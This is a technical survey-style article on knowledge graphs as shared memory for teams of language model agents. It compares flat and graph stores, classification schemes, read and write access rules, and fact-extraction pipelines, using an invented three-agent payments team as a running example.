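# Knowledge graphs as shared memory for teams of language model agents

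## What agent memory is, and what a knowledge graph adds

Agent memory is information that an AI agent keeps outside its language model, in a file or database, so that it outlasts a single run and can be added to a later prompt. A knowledge graph can serve as agent memory. It stores facts as a network in which the nodes represent things, such as a test, a service or a company, and the edges represent named relations between them. Researchers have given single agents this kind of memory since 2024, and since 2025 they have also built graphs that a whole team of agents reads and writes. They hope that a graph will help agents find facts scattered across the memory, and that a team will be able to build on what its members worked out earlier.

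### The agent loop and the blank start

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide from Anthropic, gives a short, commonly used definition of agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A program sends the model a prompt containing the task and a list of tools. The model replies with text that may include a command, such as one to run a test. The program executes the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches some limit.

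Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, put one turn of this loop into a formula. Without the index for time, it reads:

aᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ, mᵢ, Q), where mᵢ = R(M, oᵢ, Q)

Q is the task, oᵢ is what agent i observes, and mᵢ is the text that retrieval (R) fetches for that agent from the memory M. The policy πᵢ, in practice the model and the program around it, turns these into an action aᵢ. Because mᵢ has an agent index and M does not, the same notation covers one agent with a private notebook and five agents that share one memory.

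Everything a model uses in a given call must fit in its context window, the maximum number of tokens (units of text, often fragments of words) it can process at once. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the window holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has read and the model's own replies. A long run fills this window. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) lists windows from 128,000 to 10 million tokens among the models of the time. It argues that larger windows only postpone the problem, because months of conversation outgrow any of them and the one line that matters may sit among thousands of irrelevant tokens. Even before the window is full, the model recalls any one token less accurately as more are added, which Anthropic calls "context rot".

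An agent loses more when a session, one continuous run, ends. The model's parameters do not change while the agent works, so the model has the session's events only as text in its context window, and the next session starts with a new window. Anthropic lists two things that carry over between Claude Code sessions: instruction files that people write and notes that Claude writes for itself. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats a comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

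A single agent may need only a notes file to pass its work from one session to the next. In a team, each agent also relies on what the others have found out. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends a persistent store of decisions, reasons, discoveries and session summaries, which every agent reads at the start of a session and adds to at the end. The paper compares this to transactive memory in organizational theory, where a group keeps its knowledge in a lasting structure that no single member carries alone.

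### Flat stores and nearest matches

The simplest memory is a text file that the agent reads in full at every start. Once the file outgrows the window, something has to choose which parts to load. In the usual method, software splits the memory into short entries and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (its embedding) in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The software then does the same with the query, compares the query's list q with each entry's list d, often by the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the few entries that score highest:

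similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. This kind of memory is a flat store because its entries have no explicit links to one another. Document search for language models, known as retrieval-augmented generation, mostly works the same way. The difference, according to Hu and colleagues, is that document search gives access to a largely static collection, while an agent's memory changes as the agent works.

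A flat store works well when one entry holds the whole answer. In an example from Chhikara and colleagues, a user mentions being vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas in a later session. The remark and the request are close in meaning, so a similarity search has a good chance of retrieving the remark before the agent suggests a dish with meat.

The weakness appears when the answer is spread across several entries. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, attribute it to the embedding model encoding each passage in isolation. Suppose someone wants to find a Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's disease, and the collection describes thousands of Stanford professors and thousands of Alzheimer's researchers. Unless a single passage mentions both Stanford and Alzheimer's, nothing makes the right person's passages stand out from the rest.

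### The same memory as a graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Zep's *Context Graph overview*, from a company that sells memory services for agents, gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", in which Kendra and the shoes are nodes and "loves" is the edge between them. Storing a graph doesn't require special software. Kellogg (2026), an AI architect who builds teams of agents, writes in *Knowledge Graphs* that an ordinary SQL database is enough for almost anyone.

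Take an invented team of three agents that looks after a company's payments service. The Researcher reads documentation and contracts, the Coder changes the software and the Tester runs the tests. They share one graph, and at the start of March it contains these triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund-test | covers | payments-service | Tester |
| payments-service | depends_on | ledger-v1 | Coder |
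| ledger-v1 | maintained_by | Onyx | Researcher |
| ledger-v2 | maintained_by | Basalt | Researcher |

Onyx and Basalt are outside suppliers. On 10 March the Coder records that the service moved to ledger-v2 on 8 March. This adds the triple (payments-service, depends_on, ledger-v2) to the graph, and the older dependency on ledger-v1 is no longer current. Some days later the refund test fails. The Tester, in a new session with none of this in its context window, asks who maintains the ledger behind the test.

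The right answer is Basalt, but no single entry gives it. The Tester has to combine three facts: the test covers the payments service, the service depends on ledger-v2, and Basalt maintains ledger-v2. A question that requires joining two or more stored facts is called a multi-hop question, and this one takes three hops.

The same facts could instead be stored as sentences in a flat store with thousands of other notes, where a search returns the top three. The sentence about the refund test ranks high because the question mentions that test. The two sentences about who maintains which ledger also rank high, and about equally, because "maintains the ledger" matches both. The model needs the sentence about the service's move to ledger-v2 to choose between them, but that sentence doesn't mention a refund, a test or a maintainer, and it may rank below other notes about payments and ledgers. If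 it comes fourth, the model receives two suppliers and no way to choose between them. If the search returns the outdated note about ledger-v1 instead, the model has a complete and plausible chain that leads to Onyx.

A graph search matches only its starting point, the seed node, to the question. Here it finds the node refund-test, then follows "covers" to payments-service, "depends_on" to ledger-v2, and "maintained_by" to Basalt. The search can retrieve the middle fact even if it doesn't resemble the question, because the fact is connected to a node the search has already reached. Three different agents wrote the entries along this path, and none of them needed to have all the facts in its own context window.

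All this depends on accurate records. If the Coder had written "payment-svc" and the software had not recognized it as another name for the same service, the path would have ended after one hop. If the old dependency had still been marked as current alongside the new one, the search would have returned both Onyx and Basalt. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, a facility that changes its operator, to describe a problem that correct retrieval doesn't solve. An agent may look up the new operator correctly and still send its message to the old one, because a plan it saved earlier names the old one.

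A flat store can also answer the Tester's question if all three facts get into the prompt, because in both designs the model itself combines the facts into an answer. The agent can load the whole store if it has five entries, or search several times if it has five thousand. The first search finds payments-service, a second search for what that service depends on finds ledger-v2, and a third finds Basalt. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems join passages this way, with extra model calls. But they argue that even perfectly executed repeated search often fails on what they call path-finding questions, like the one about the Stanford professor, where the first step returns thousands of candidates and only the overlap of two conditions identifies the right one. The refund question is easier because each step leads to only one current fact, so for the payments team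 the graph mainly saves steps and removes some chances for error.

Flat memory and knowledge graphs differ less than their names suggest. In *Graph-based Agent Memory*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat flat memory as a degenerate graph. They describe a log as a chain, and a store of embeddings as a graph in which every entry connects to every other with a weight equal to their similarity. In these terms, a developer who moves from an embedding store to a knowledge graph replaces one general relation, "resembles", with specific ones such as "depends_on".

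Specific relations can also record which entries support or contradict others, as explicit edges that a program can query. Logs and summaries leave this implicit, as *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Kellogg, who keeps a graph of AI news, told an agent to report anything "surprising", meaning anything that conflicted with what was already in the graph. Over the next twelve hours, he received a stream of items he says he would otherwise have missed. His earlier attempts with plain text needed so much prompting that he had in effect designed a graph's categories.

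Kellogg is otherwise critical of knowledge graphs. He writes that they are hard to construct and lose whatever their designers did not think worth a category. In the payments graph, for example, the Coder may have moved the service to ledger-v2 because ledger-v1 rounded some refunds wrongly. The triple (payments-service, depends_on, ledger-v2) records the move but not the reason. A one-line note in a text file would have preserved the reason, which the Tester might need when a refund test fails.

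### From document search to team memory

Knowledge graphs are much older than language model agents, but building one from ordinary text used to take hand-written rules or statistical pattern matching. Language models made extracting a graph from text easy to set up, and the first prominent uses of graphs built this way were in document search.

In April 2024, Edge, Trinh and colleagues presented Microsoft's GraphRAG in *From Local to Global*. A model reads a collection piece by piece, lists the entities and relationships it finds, and merges them into one graph. An algorithm then divides the graph into communities of closely connected nodes, and the model writes a summary of each. The summaries are meant to help answer questions about the whole collection, such as what its main themes are, which a few passages can't answer. HippoRAG followed in May and was designed for multi-hop questions.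 It starts from the entities in the query and spreads probability outward along the edges, so that a node near both "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's" receives more than a node near only one. Its design is based on a theory that the hippocampus holds an index to memories stored in the cortex, and the paper introducing it already described it as long-term memory for language models.

In *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, July 2024), a single agent builds a graph from its own experience as it explores text-based games. At every step, the model extracts triples from what the agent has just observed, removes stored edges that the new triples make obsolete, and adds the new ones. It also keeps the raw observation and links it to the triples that came from it. Frequent updates are necessary when the task is to return misplaced objects to the right rooms, because an object's recorded location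 may be out of date.

In January, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) combined the two lines of work in *Zep*, a commercial memory service for agents that deal with customers and business data. They credit AriGraph for the separation of raw episodes from extracted facts and GraphRAG for the communities, and they attach dates to the facts. In February, *From RAG to Memory* (2025) presented a second version of HippoRAG, and its title reflects the shift from retrieval to memory. Mem0, released in April, has a flat version and a graph version, which allowed a direct comparison.

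**Graphs for teams (2025 and 2026).** G-Memory (2025) stores the experience of a group of cooperating agents in linked form. In *MemCo* (2026), from October, each agent keeps a graph of the situations it met, the actions it took and the feedback it got, and shares only selected records, such as successful workflows, repairs and failures. *OpenKAGE* (2026), a month later, puts the team's knowledge into one common graph. Each agent distils its own experiences, and a language model with write access to the graph then merges the results. The model is told to use only common names in the graph, and never names that contain a coordinate, a day number or the word "my". Only the agent that coined such a name would understand it, just as "my branch" in the Coder's notes would be no use to the Tester.

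## The main ways to classify graph-based agent memory

GraphRAG's index of a document collection and *OpenKAGE*'s record of what a group of agents learned in Minecraft are both graphs, but they have little else in common. Since December 2025, at least four groups of researchers have proposed schemes for classifying such designs. The schemes overlap considerably but sometimes classify the same system differently. They also mostly leave out who may write to and read a graph that a team shares.

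### Duration, content and structure

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed scheme for graphs in their February 2026 survey. They divide agent memory by how long it lasts, what it contains and whether its entries have explicit links.

Short-term memory holds the current conversation, the reasoning in progress and temporary values, and an agent usually drops it when the task ends. Long-term memory persists across sessions. Any graph that a team keeps between sessions is long-term memory, so this division doesn't help to tell such graphs apart.

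The division by content separates knowledge from experience. Knowledge memory holds facts and rules that don't depend on who is asking, such as the rules of a game or a shop's product database. Developers usually load it in advance, and it changes slowly. Experience memory records particular events, such as a customer wanting a vegetarian lasagna, a trading strategy losing money, or the standard grip failing on a wet mug.

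The payments graph shows how easily knowledge and experience can be confused. The payments service's dependency on ledger-v2 looks like knowledge because anyone can check it. But it also looks like experience, because the Coder recorded it while working and the dependency it replaced had been true only days before. Yang and colleagues have the same difficulty. They recommend knowledge graphs for static facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, yet their examples of how to build one are AriGraph and Mem0, which extract triples from whatever the agent has just observed or heard.

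The division by structure is the one that matters most here. Memory without explicit links includes buffers of recent messages, stores of embeddings, and logs. Memory with explicit links takes the general form of a graph that changes over time:

Gₜ = (Vₜ, Eₜ, Xₜ)

V is the set of nodes, E is the set of edges, and X is the data the software attaches to them, such as text, an embedding or a date.

Yang and colleagues also divide a memory's life cycle into four stages. Suppose the Coder writes in a chat that payments moved to the new ledger on the 8th. In extraction, a model turns this message into a triple. In storage, the software attaches the triple to the node for the payments service. Days later, in retrieval, the software finds that triple and its neighbors in response to a question from the Tester. Evolution covers changes to the graph in the meantime. The software may mark the old dependency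 as obsolete, merge two names for one service or prune entries that no agent uses. It may also infer new links, for example that A leads to C if A causes B and B causes C.

These changes can make a graph more consistent, but they can't show that it is accurate. Yang and colleagues therefore also describe a second kind of evolution, in which the agent acts on its environment and corrects the memory based on the result. For instance, the Tester could send a request to the running service and see which ledger responds.

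### Five storage structures

Most of the differences between graph designs lie in the storage stage, where Yang and colleagues distinguish five structures.

A **knowledge graph** consists of a set of entities N, a set of relation types R and a set of triples T ⊆ N × R × N, where each triple links one entity to another through a relation type. The graph keeps the name and direction of every relation, so a program can follow an exact path from the refund test to Basalt. It loses whatever can't be expressed as a relation between two entities, including the original wording, the reason for a decision and any doubt the writer had.

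A **hierarchical memory** groups similar entries, writes a summary above each group, and then summarizes the summaries. MemTree, a memory for conversations, sends each new item down a tree towards the most similar existing node, opens a new branch if nothing is close, and rewrites the summaries of all the nodes above the item. A broad question, such as which suppliers the payments team relies on, may then need only one summary near the top. However, summaries lose detail, and they can go out of date. One written in February may still name Onyx after the entry beneath it has changed, unless every update also changes the summaries above it, as in MemTree. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* adds that a summary can turn a passing remark into a lasting trait. The software can check for this if each summary links back to its evidence, but every added layer is more to keep consistent.

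A **temporal graph** adds a time to each triple, giving (subject, relation, object, time), or adds a start and an end date. The graph can then hold both ledger dependencies and show that one ended on 8 March. Some systems keep two timelines, one for when a fact held and one for when the software recorded it. Dates also allow checks that a plain graph can't make. MemoTime, a system for answering questions about events, accepts a chain of three facts only if t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ t₃, so it never presents a later event as the cause of an earlier one. A temporal graph keeps the history but depends on correct dates, which people rarely state plainly. TReMu, another of the survey's examples, therefore separates the day someone said "last Friday" from the day they meant.

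**Hypergraph.** An ordinary edge joins two nodes, while a hypergraph edge can join more, so it can record a fact that involves three things. Yang and colleagues give the example of three drugs that cause a side effect only in combination. A graph with only the drugs as nodes can record this as three edges, one for an interaction between each pair, but all three edges are false if any two of the drugs are safe together. The same edges would also describe three drugs that are dangerous in any pair, so the graph can't distinguish the two cases.

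A hypergraph avoids this by letting one edge connect any number of nodes. In an ordinary graph, E ⊆ V × V, so every edge is a pair of nodes. In a hypergraph, E ⊆ 2ⱽ, where 2ⱽ is the set of all subsets of V, so {A, B, C, side effect} can be a single edge. HyperGraphRAG, a document-search system, attaches the original sentence to each such edge and searches for matching entities and edges at once. Hypergraphs also suit tables, because one edge can hold a whole row.

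An ordinary graph can record the interaction without loss by making it a node, with one edge to each of the three drugs and one to the side effect. AriGraph does something similar when it links the node for one observation to every triple that came from it. Binary edges therefore break up a three-party fact only if the graph has no node for that fact, which narrows the argument for hypergraphs. With such a node, the path from drug to side effect takes two hops instead of one, and the search has to collect all the node's neighbors to report the interaction correctly. In either design, the model that reads the text must first notice that the three drugs belong together.

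**Hybrid.** A hybrid pairs a graph with another kind of store. Optimus-1, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores crafting recipes in a directed graph and its past successes and failures in a separate pool, which it searches by similarity. The payments team could keep the dependency on ledger-v2 in the graph and the note about wrongly rounded refunds in a text store. That would preserve much of what triples lose. But if the dependency later changes, the team has to update both stores, or an agent that finds only the old note will still be badly informed.

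Yang and colleagues match relational graphs to exact, multi-step questions, hierarchies to compression, and temporal graphs to facts that change, but they don't rank the five types. A system can also combine types. Zep, for example, is both a temporal graph and a hierarchy because it has dated facts and communities.

### Three other schemes

The December 2025 survey by Hu and colleagues covers more than graphs and sorts memory by forms, functions and dynamics. Form is the medium that holds the memory. It can be discrete units outside the model (such as text), the model's parameters, or its internal states while it runs. All the graphs described here take the first form, which people can read and edit. To store the move to ledger-v2 in the parameters, a developer would have to retrain the model, which might damage what it had already learned.

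Function is the memory's purpose. Factual memory records what the agent knows about users and the world, experiential memory improves how it solves problems, and working memory manages the current task. Hu and colleagues consider the older split between short-term and long-term memory insufficient, because the same store can serve as either, depending on when the software writes to it and reads from it. Dynamics covers the formation, evolution and retrieval of memory. These stages nearly match the life cycle of Yang and colleagues, except that Hu and colleagues put storage under forms.

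Within external memory, Hu and colleagues distinguish three layouts. Flat memory is easy to extend and prune, but repetition and noise build up as it grows. Planar memory links entries within a single layer, which takes more work to build and search. Hierarchical memory has several linked layers, so a search can move sideways to related entries or up and down between detail and summary. Its complexity makes efficient retrieval harder, and the best arrangement of layers remains an open problem.

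*Graph-Based Personalized Memory*, the September 2026 survey of memories about individual users, has five layouts: flat graphs, hierarchies, hypergraphs, hybrids and multiple separate graphs. Unlike a flat store, a flat graph has explicit, named edges. It lacks only layers, so Hu and colleagues would call it planar. Mem0's graph variant is one example. The survey's only example of multiple separate graphs is DEMENTIA-PLAN, which keeps a patient's daily routine separate from their life story. Yang and colleagues use time to define a separate structure, but in this survey it is a property that any layout can have.

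The September survey's more useful contribution may be its list of the purposes nodes serve. Some nodes preserve evidence, such as the Coder's original message. Others hold facts extracted from that evidence, generalizations across many facts, or entities specific to one subject, such as a patient's medication. One node may serve several of these purposes. The list distinguishes designs that a classification by layout would group together. For example, two flat graphs with the same facts differ greatly if only one keeps the messages the facts came from.

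Zhou, Li and colleagues (June 2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, treat memory as a database problem and divide a memory system into four modules: representation and storage, extraction, retrieval and routing, and maintenance. These again correspond to the four stages of the life cycle, but here each module has a list of options, and a system is described by one choice from each. Zep, for example, stores a dated graph in a graph database, extracts triples according to a schema, combines embedding search with keyword search and edge traversal, and marks outdated facts as invalid without deleting them. Mem0's graph variant makes similar choices for extraction and maintenance but splits its data between a graph database and an embedding store. A-Mem, a 2025 system that stores memories as linked notes, lets a language model rewrite and prune the notes. Because the modules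 are separate, an experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed, which a single label such as "hierarchical" doesn't allow.

The schemes use similar terms but classify some systems differently. Yang and colleagues treat MemTree as a standard example of a hierarchy, while Hu and colleagues count it as planar because its tree lies within one layer. Hu and colleagues also classify A-Mem as planar, while Zhou and colleagues classify it as a composite of several kinds of storage. Hu and colleagues even list Reflexion, an agent that stores written feedback on its own attempts, under both flat and planar memory. Comparisons of hierarchical and planar memory are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose definitions they use.

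### Is a flat store only a degenerate graph?

Yang and colleagues are right that a store of embeddings can be described as a fully connected graph, and a short construction shows why. Take n entries with embeddings d₁ to dₙ, make each one a node, and give the edge between entries i and j the weight

wᵢⱼ = similarity(dᵢ, dⱼ)

If a system adds a query as a temporary node and connects it to every entry by the same rule, following the node's k heaviest edges returns the same list as an ordinary similarity search.

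This mostly unifies vocabulary, which has some practical value. A developer can describe flat stores, graphs and mixtures of the two in the same terms, and can move between them in steps, for example by keeping only the strongest similarity edges and then adding named relations. *OpenKAGE* mixes the two in one graph. Its text records have named relations, but its skills, which are short programs the agents have written, are nodes without edges. An agent finds a skill by comparing its goal with a one-line description of the skill's purpose, as it would in a flat store.

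In this construction, a similarity search uses only the n temporary edges that start at the query. A store with 10,000 notes also has 49,995,000 edges between its entries, and deleting them all would not change the results. The same store can therefore be described as a graph with every possible edge or, under the general definition of Yang and colleagues, as a graph with no edges and with the embeddings attached to the nodes as part of X.

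Similarity edges also lack some useful properties of named relations. The software computes them from the embeddings, so they add no information beyond what the embeddings contain. They have no direction, because i is as similar to j as j is to i, whereas "depends on" holds one way only. They also don't show when one note replaces another. The notes "payments depends on ledger-v1" and "payments depends on ledger-v2" are almost the same sentence, so they would have a very heavy edge between them even if the second made the first obsolete.

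A graph can do worse than a flat store, even though a flat store is a special case of a graph. The graph would do at least as well if it kept every entry in full and the search could always fall back on similarity, but real graphs often don't keep full entries. When a model turns the Coder's explanation into a triple and the software discards the text, the graph no longer contains everything the flat store would.

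A description that fits every store, good or bad, also can't predict which one will answer more questions. That depends on what the model extracted, whether the edges are right and whether the search follows the useful ones. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Mem0 scored about the same with its graph store as without it. Yang and colleagues report better results for graph memories in several applications, but the degenerate-graph argument doesn't support that empirical claim.

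### Who may write and who may read

None of the four schemes classifies systems by which agents can access the memory. Yang and colleagues mention "role-aware memory access" once, in their closing list of unsolved problems. Zhou and colleagues compare 14 systems by representation, storage, extraction, retrieval and maintenance, none of which concerns who reads or writes the memory. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory* is about one user's information and sorts graphs by their arrangement.

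Hu and colleagues name shared memory as a research frontier, but they don't classify memories by which agents can access them. They place Intrinsic Memory Agents among the planar graphs, though each of its agents has a private memory and also writes to a common one. Their retrieval formula, mᵢ = R(M, oᵢ, Q), also leaves out access, since neither the memory M nor the retrieval function R has an agent index. Two agents that observe the same thing therefore retrieve the same text, whatever their roles. A rule that the Tester may not see supplier contracts would need a separate Rᵢ or Mᵢ for each agent.

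The omission largely reflects the systems the schemes describe. *AIM* (2026), which proposes a memory with access control for several users and agents, calls the general memory architectures it reviews "fundamentally single-agent and single-user". It discusses designs for shared memory separately, including Collaborative Memory, which records the permissions of each user and agent and keeps private and shared stores apart.

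Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, come closest to filling the gap. They classify each stored item, rather than the whole system, along six axes. Two of these bear on access. Scope is the user, task, tool, period or group for which the item may be used, and authority is what permits the item to influence an action. For example, the Tester may be allowed to read that Basalt maintains ledger-v2 but not to open a paid support case based on that fact. The other four axes are whether the item can change, where it came from, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for their survey and found that the literature focuses much more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it. Their own definitions cover who may use an item but not who may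 create or change one.

Graph memories should also be classified by their write rules, because the same graph behaves differently under different rules. If all three agents on the payments team can edit any triple, the Researcher might find an old contract and restore ledger-v1 as the current dependency. Letting only a triple's author change it prevents that mistake, but a wrong entry then stays until its author corrects it. The team can also send all proposed changes to one model that merges them. That model resolves any conflicts, but its bad decisions reach every agent.

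*OpenKAGE* combines these rules. Each agent's graph has a private layer for what happened to that agent and a shareable layer of general lessons. The model that maintains the shared graph receives only the shareable layers. It may reword and merge lessons but cannot change skills, which only their authors can revise or retire. By the September survey's definitions, OpenKAGE is closest to the layout with multiple graphs, though it divides them by owner, while DEMENTIA-PLAN divides them by subject.

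The table below applies these distinctions to six systems. The layouts of Zep, A-Mem, HippoRAG 2 and G-Memory follow Hu and colleagues. For Mem0's graph variant, the table uses "planar" in place of the term "flat graph". OpenKAGE is newer than all four schemes, so its entry describes its layers directly. "Unspecified" means the schemes have no rule for distinguishing one reading agent from another.

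| System | Nodes and links | Layout | Main content | Who writes | Who reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | Episodes, entities and communities, with dated relations | Hierarchical | Facts | Extraction software | Unspecified |
| Mem0, graph variant | Entities and labelled relations | Planar | Facts | Extraction software | Unspecified |
| A-Mem | Notes and links to related notes | Planar | Facts | Extraction software; a model revises the notes | Unspecified |
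| HippoRAG 2 | Phrases and passages | Hierarchical | Facts | Extraction software | Unspecified |
| G-Memory | Insights, past queries and records of interactions | Hierarchical | Experience | Software, from the team's past work | The team |
| OpenKAGE | Concepts with named relations; skills without edges | Two layers per agent, plus a shared graph | Experience | Each agent in its own graph; a merging model in the shared one; authors for skills | The owner, for its own graph; all agents, for the shared one |

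HippoRAG 2 and G-Memory have the same layout in the table, but HippoRAG 2 indexes text for any model that sends a query, while G-Memory stores what a group of agents did together. This difference matters most to a team of agents, and layout alone doesn't show it.

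## Turning conversations and logs into nodes and edges

Agents work in prose and command output, so a graph memory needs software that turns this text into triples. According to *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, Zep extracts entities and facts from each new message, matches the entities to nodes already in the graph, removes duplicate facts and deals with conflicts. Most graph memories use some version of this process.

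Suppose the Coder posts this in the payments team's chat on 10 March: "I moved payment svc to ledger-v2 two days ago because v1 rounded some refunds wrongly."

### One message, step by step

The first step is to choose how much text to process at a time. Zep treats each message as one unit, called an episode. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, instead have a model read all of a user's messages from a conversation as one continuous story. Processing single messages makes it easy to record where a fact came from, but some messages make little sense alone. If the Coder's next message is "It passes now", a model that sees only that message can't identify what passes.

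The software then sends the text to a language model with instructions and a required output format. The prompt in *REMem* (2026) asks for a subject, a predicate, an object and the time of the message, plus the time of the event if the text gives one. The one in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) forbids pronouns and relative dates, so that each fact makes sense on its own. Under rules like these, a model might extract two facts from the Coder's message:

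- (payment svc, depends_on, ledger-v2), from 8 March
- (ledger-v1, has_fault, rounds some refunds wrongly)

The model turned "two days ago" into a date and "v1" into a full name. It also inferred that a service that moves to a ledger depends on the ledger. Neither triple records that the fault caused the move.

The graph has a node called payments-service but none called "payment svc". Entity resolution means deciding whether two names refer to the same thing and merging their nodes if they do. *Scalaris* (2026), a memory design for business assistants, combines exact matching, spelling similarity and embedding similarity, and creates a new entity if it finds no match.

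Spelling is a poor guide to whether two names refer to the same thing. It takes six single-character edits to turn "payment svc" into "payments-service", but only one to turn "ledger-v1" into "ledger-v2". A spelling rule loose enough to merge the two names for the service would also merge the two ledgers, even if it adjusted for name length. Embeddings may have the same problem, because the names of two versions of one product mean nearly the same thing.

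A language model can do better if it also sees what the graph already contains. In the graph, payments-service depends on ledger-v1, and the message describes a move away from v1, so the two names very probably refer to one service. But the number of possible matches grows with the graph, which is one reason *Memory in the LLM Era* gives for why Zep is slow to write to memory.

HippoRAG keeps both nodes and adds a synonym edge between them if their similarity exceeds a threshold, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), so it doesn't have to decide whether to merge them. The path from the refund test to Basalt then takes four hops instead of three, but a wrong link is easier to remove than a wrong merge is to undo. This matters when evidence comes late. In personal data, one source may call a person "mom" while another uses her legal name, and *Time and Space* (2026) notes that the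 evidence to connect them may arrive months later.

Once it has matched the name, the software stores the edge (payments-service, depends_on, ledger-v2) with its start date and a pointer to the Coder's message. The pointer lets the Tester open the message and read why the service moved. How to handle the older dependency on ledger-v1 is a separate decision.

### What to put in the graph

A developer can let the model name relations freely or give it a fixed list. With free naming, the model might write "depends_on" in March, "now_uses" in April and "switched_to" in May, and a search that follows only "depends_on" would miss the last two. A fixed list prevents this, but it has the weakness Kellogg pointed out. If it has no relation for faults, the rounding error never enters the graph. Hu, Wei and colleagues fix the entity types instead. Their prompt lists sixteen, including Person, Event,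 Duration and Health, and ends with "Other".

A node can be a bare name or carry a written description. In one test case from Hu, Wei and colleagues, a user asks what they cooked for a friend a couple of days ago. A search over entity names returned vague nodes such as "RECIPE IDEAS", while a search over descriptions found the node "LAST WEEKEND", whose description mentioned a chocolate cake for a friend's birthday party. Descriptions also improved retrieval in their wider tests, but the software has to revise them as it merges nodes. *Scalaris* limits each entity's summary to 250 characters. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) makes the fact itself the node and stores its text, embedding and dates, which keeps the Coder's reason for the move.

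A system can also keep the original text, as Zep and AriGraph do. This takes more storage, and an agent that reads the originals uses more of its context window. But the originals are the only way to recover what extraction missed. For example, if the team later adds a relation for faults, it can run the new extraction prompt over the old messages.

### A minimal example

Model Context Protocol's *Knowledge Graph Memory Server* (2025) shows that a graph memory needs little software. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting language models to tools, and the project publishes this server as a basic example in the `src/memory` folder of its `modelcontextprotocol/servers` repository.

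The server stores entities, relations and observations. An entity has a unique name, a type and a list of observations, which are short texts that should each hold one fact. A relation connects two entities by name and has a direction and a type, as in "John_Smith works_at Anthropic". The type can be any text.

The agent's own model, not the server, extracts information from the conversation. It calls the server's nine tools to create, delete, search and open entries in a plain text file. For the Coder's message, the model could create the relation from payments-service to ledger-v2, then add an observation to payments-service: "Moved to ledger-v2 on 8 March because ledger-v1 rounded some refunds wrongly." Neither entities nor relations have a field for a date or a source, so the model has to put both in an observation to keep them.

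Entity resolution is also up to the model. The server skips a new entity only if the exact name already exists, so a request to create "payment svc" produces a second node if the service is already stored under another name. The tool for adding observations fails if the entity doesn't exist, and the error may prompt the agent to look up the right name.

Models also often ignore the server unless told to use it, so an engineering guide from VIPS recommends a system prompt that tells the model to search the graph at the start of each chat and to save new facts. The Model Context Protocol project's own sample prompt lists what to save, such as a user's job title, habits and goals. The payments team's list would instead need to cover services, suppliers and test failures.

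### Three ways extraction fails

A graph may lack a fact because the model missed it or because the software never gave the model the text. Hu, Wei and colleagues built their graph only from users' messages, after a model had discarded those it classified as uninformative. The system did poorly on questions about what the assistant had said. Larger models made this worse because they filtered more strictly.

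The damage depends on which fact is missing. If the graph lacks the triple (ledger-v2, maintained_by, Basalt), the Tester's search stops at ledger-v2, and the Tester can see that something is missing. But if it lacks the triple for the move to ledger-v2, the search follows the old path and returns Onyx with no sign of a problem.

Losses also add up along a path. If a model extracts each fact with probability r, and its errors are independent, all the facts on a path of k facts reach the graph with probability rᵏ. Assume that r is 0.8. The three facts between the refund test and Basalt then all get through with probability

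0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so about half of such paths are broken before any search begins. For nine in ten to survive, r would have to be about 0.965.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A filter that drops a message loses all its facts together, so a path whose facts all come from one message survives more often than this formula predicts. Repetition also helps: if a fact appears in two messages, each with an independent 0.8 chance of preserving it, the fact survives with probability 0.96, and a path of three such facts survives with probability 0.885.

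**False merges.** If the software treats ledger-v1 and ledger-v2 as one node, every path that reaches either ledger leads to both suppliers. The search for the refund test's ledger returns Onyx and Basalt, and nothing in the graph shows which is right. To separate the ledgers again, the software needs the original messages to work out which edges belonged to which ledger.

**Duplicate nodes.** If the software creates a separate node for "payment svc", payments-service has no link to ledger-v2. The search stops at payments-service if an agent has already marked the old dependency as ended. Otherwise, it continues to ledger-v1 and returns Onyx.

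Hu, Wei and colleagues report a case in which two names for the same object were never connected. A user asked how much a painting of a sunset was worth compared with its price. The graph search retrieved the answer, triple the price, but under the name "flea market find". The model didn't link the two names and replied that it had no specific information about the painting. The same model answered correctly when given longer notes from a flat store.

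### How many facts reach the memory

Most memory tests only ask questions at the end, so a wrong answer could come from extraction, updating, search or the model that writes the reply. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) test these stages separately in *HaluMem*. They used language models to invent 20 users with jobs, preferences and life events, and to write their conversations with an assistant. The conversations come with 3,467 questions and a list of 14,948 facts that a memory system should store. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and rated 95.7% of the items correct.

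The test feeds the sessions to a memory system in order. After each session with reference facts, GPT-4o compares what the system has stored with those facts. Recall is the share of reference facts that the system extracted. Accuracy is the average score of everything it extracted, and invented or wrong entries lower it. The assistant in the sessions also mentions 2,648 false details that the user never confirms, which a good system should ignore. In the Medium version, each user has about 160,000 tokens of conversation. The Long version adds irrelevant exchanges, such as mathematics problems, to bring each user's total to about a million tokens.

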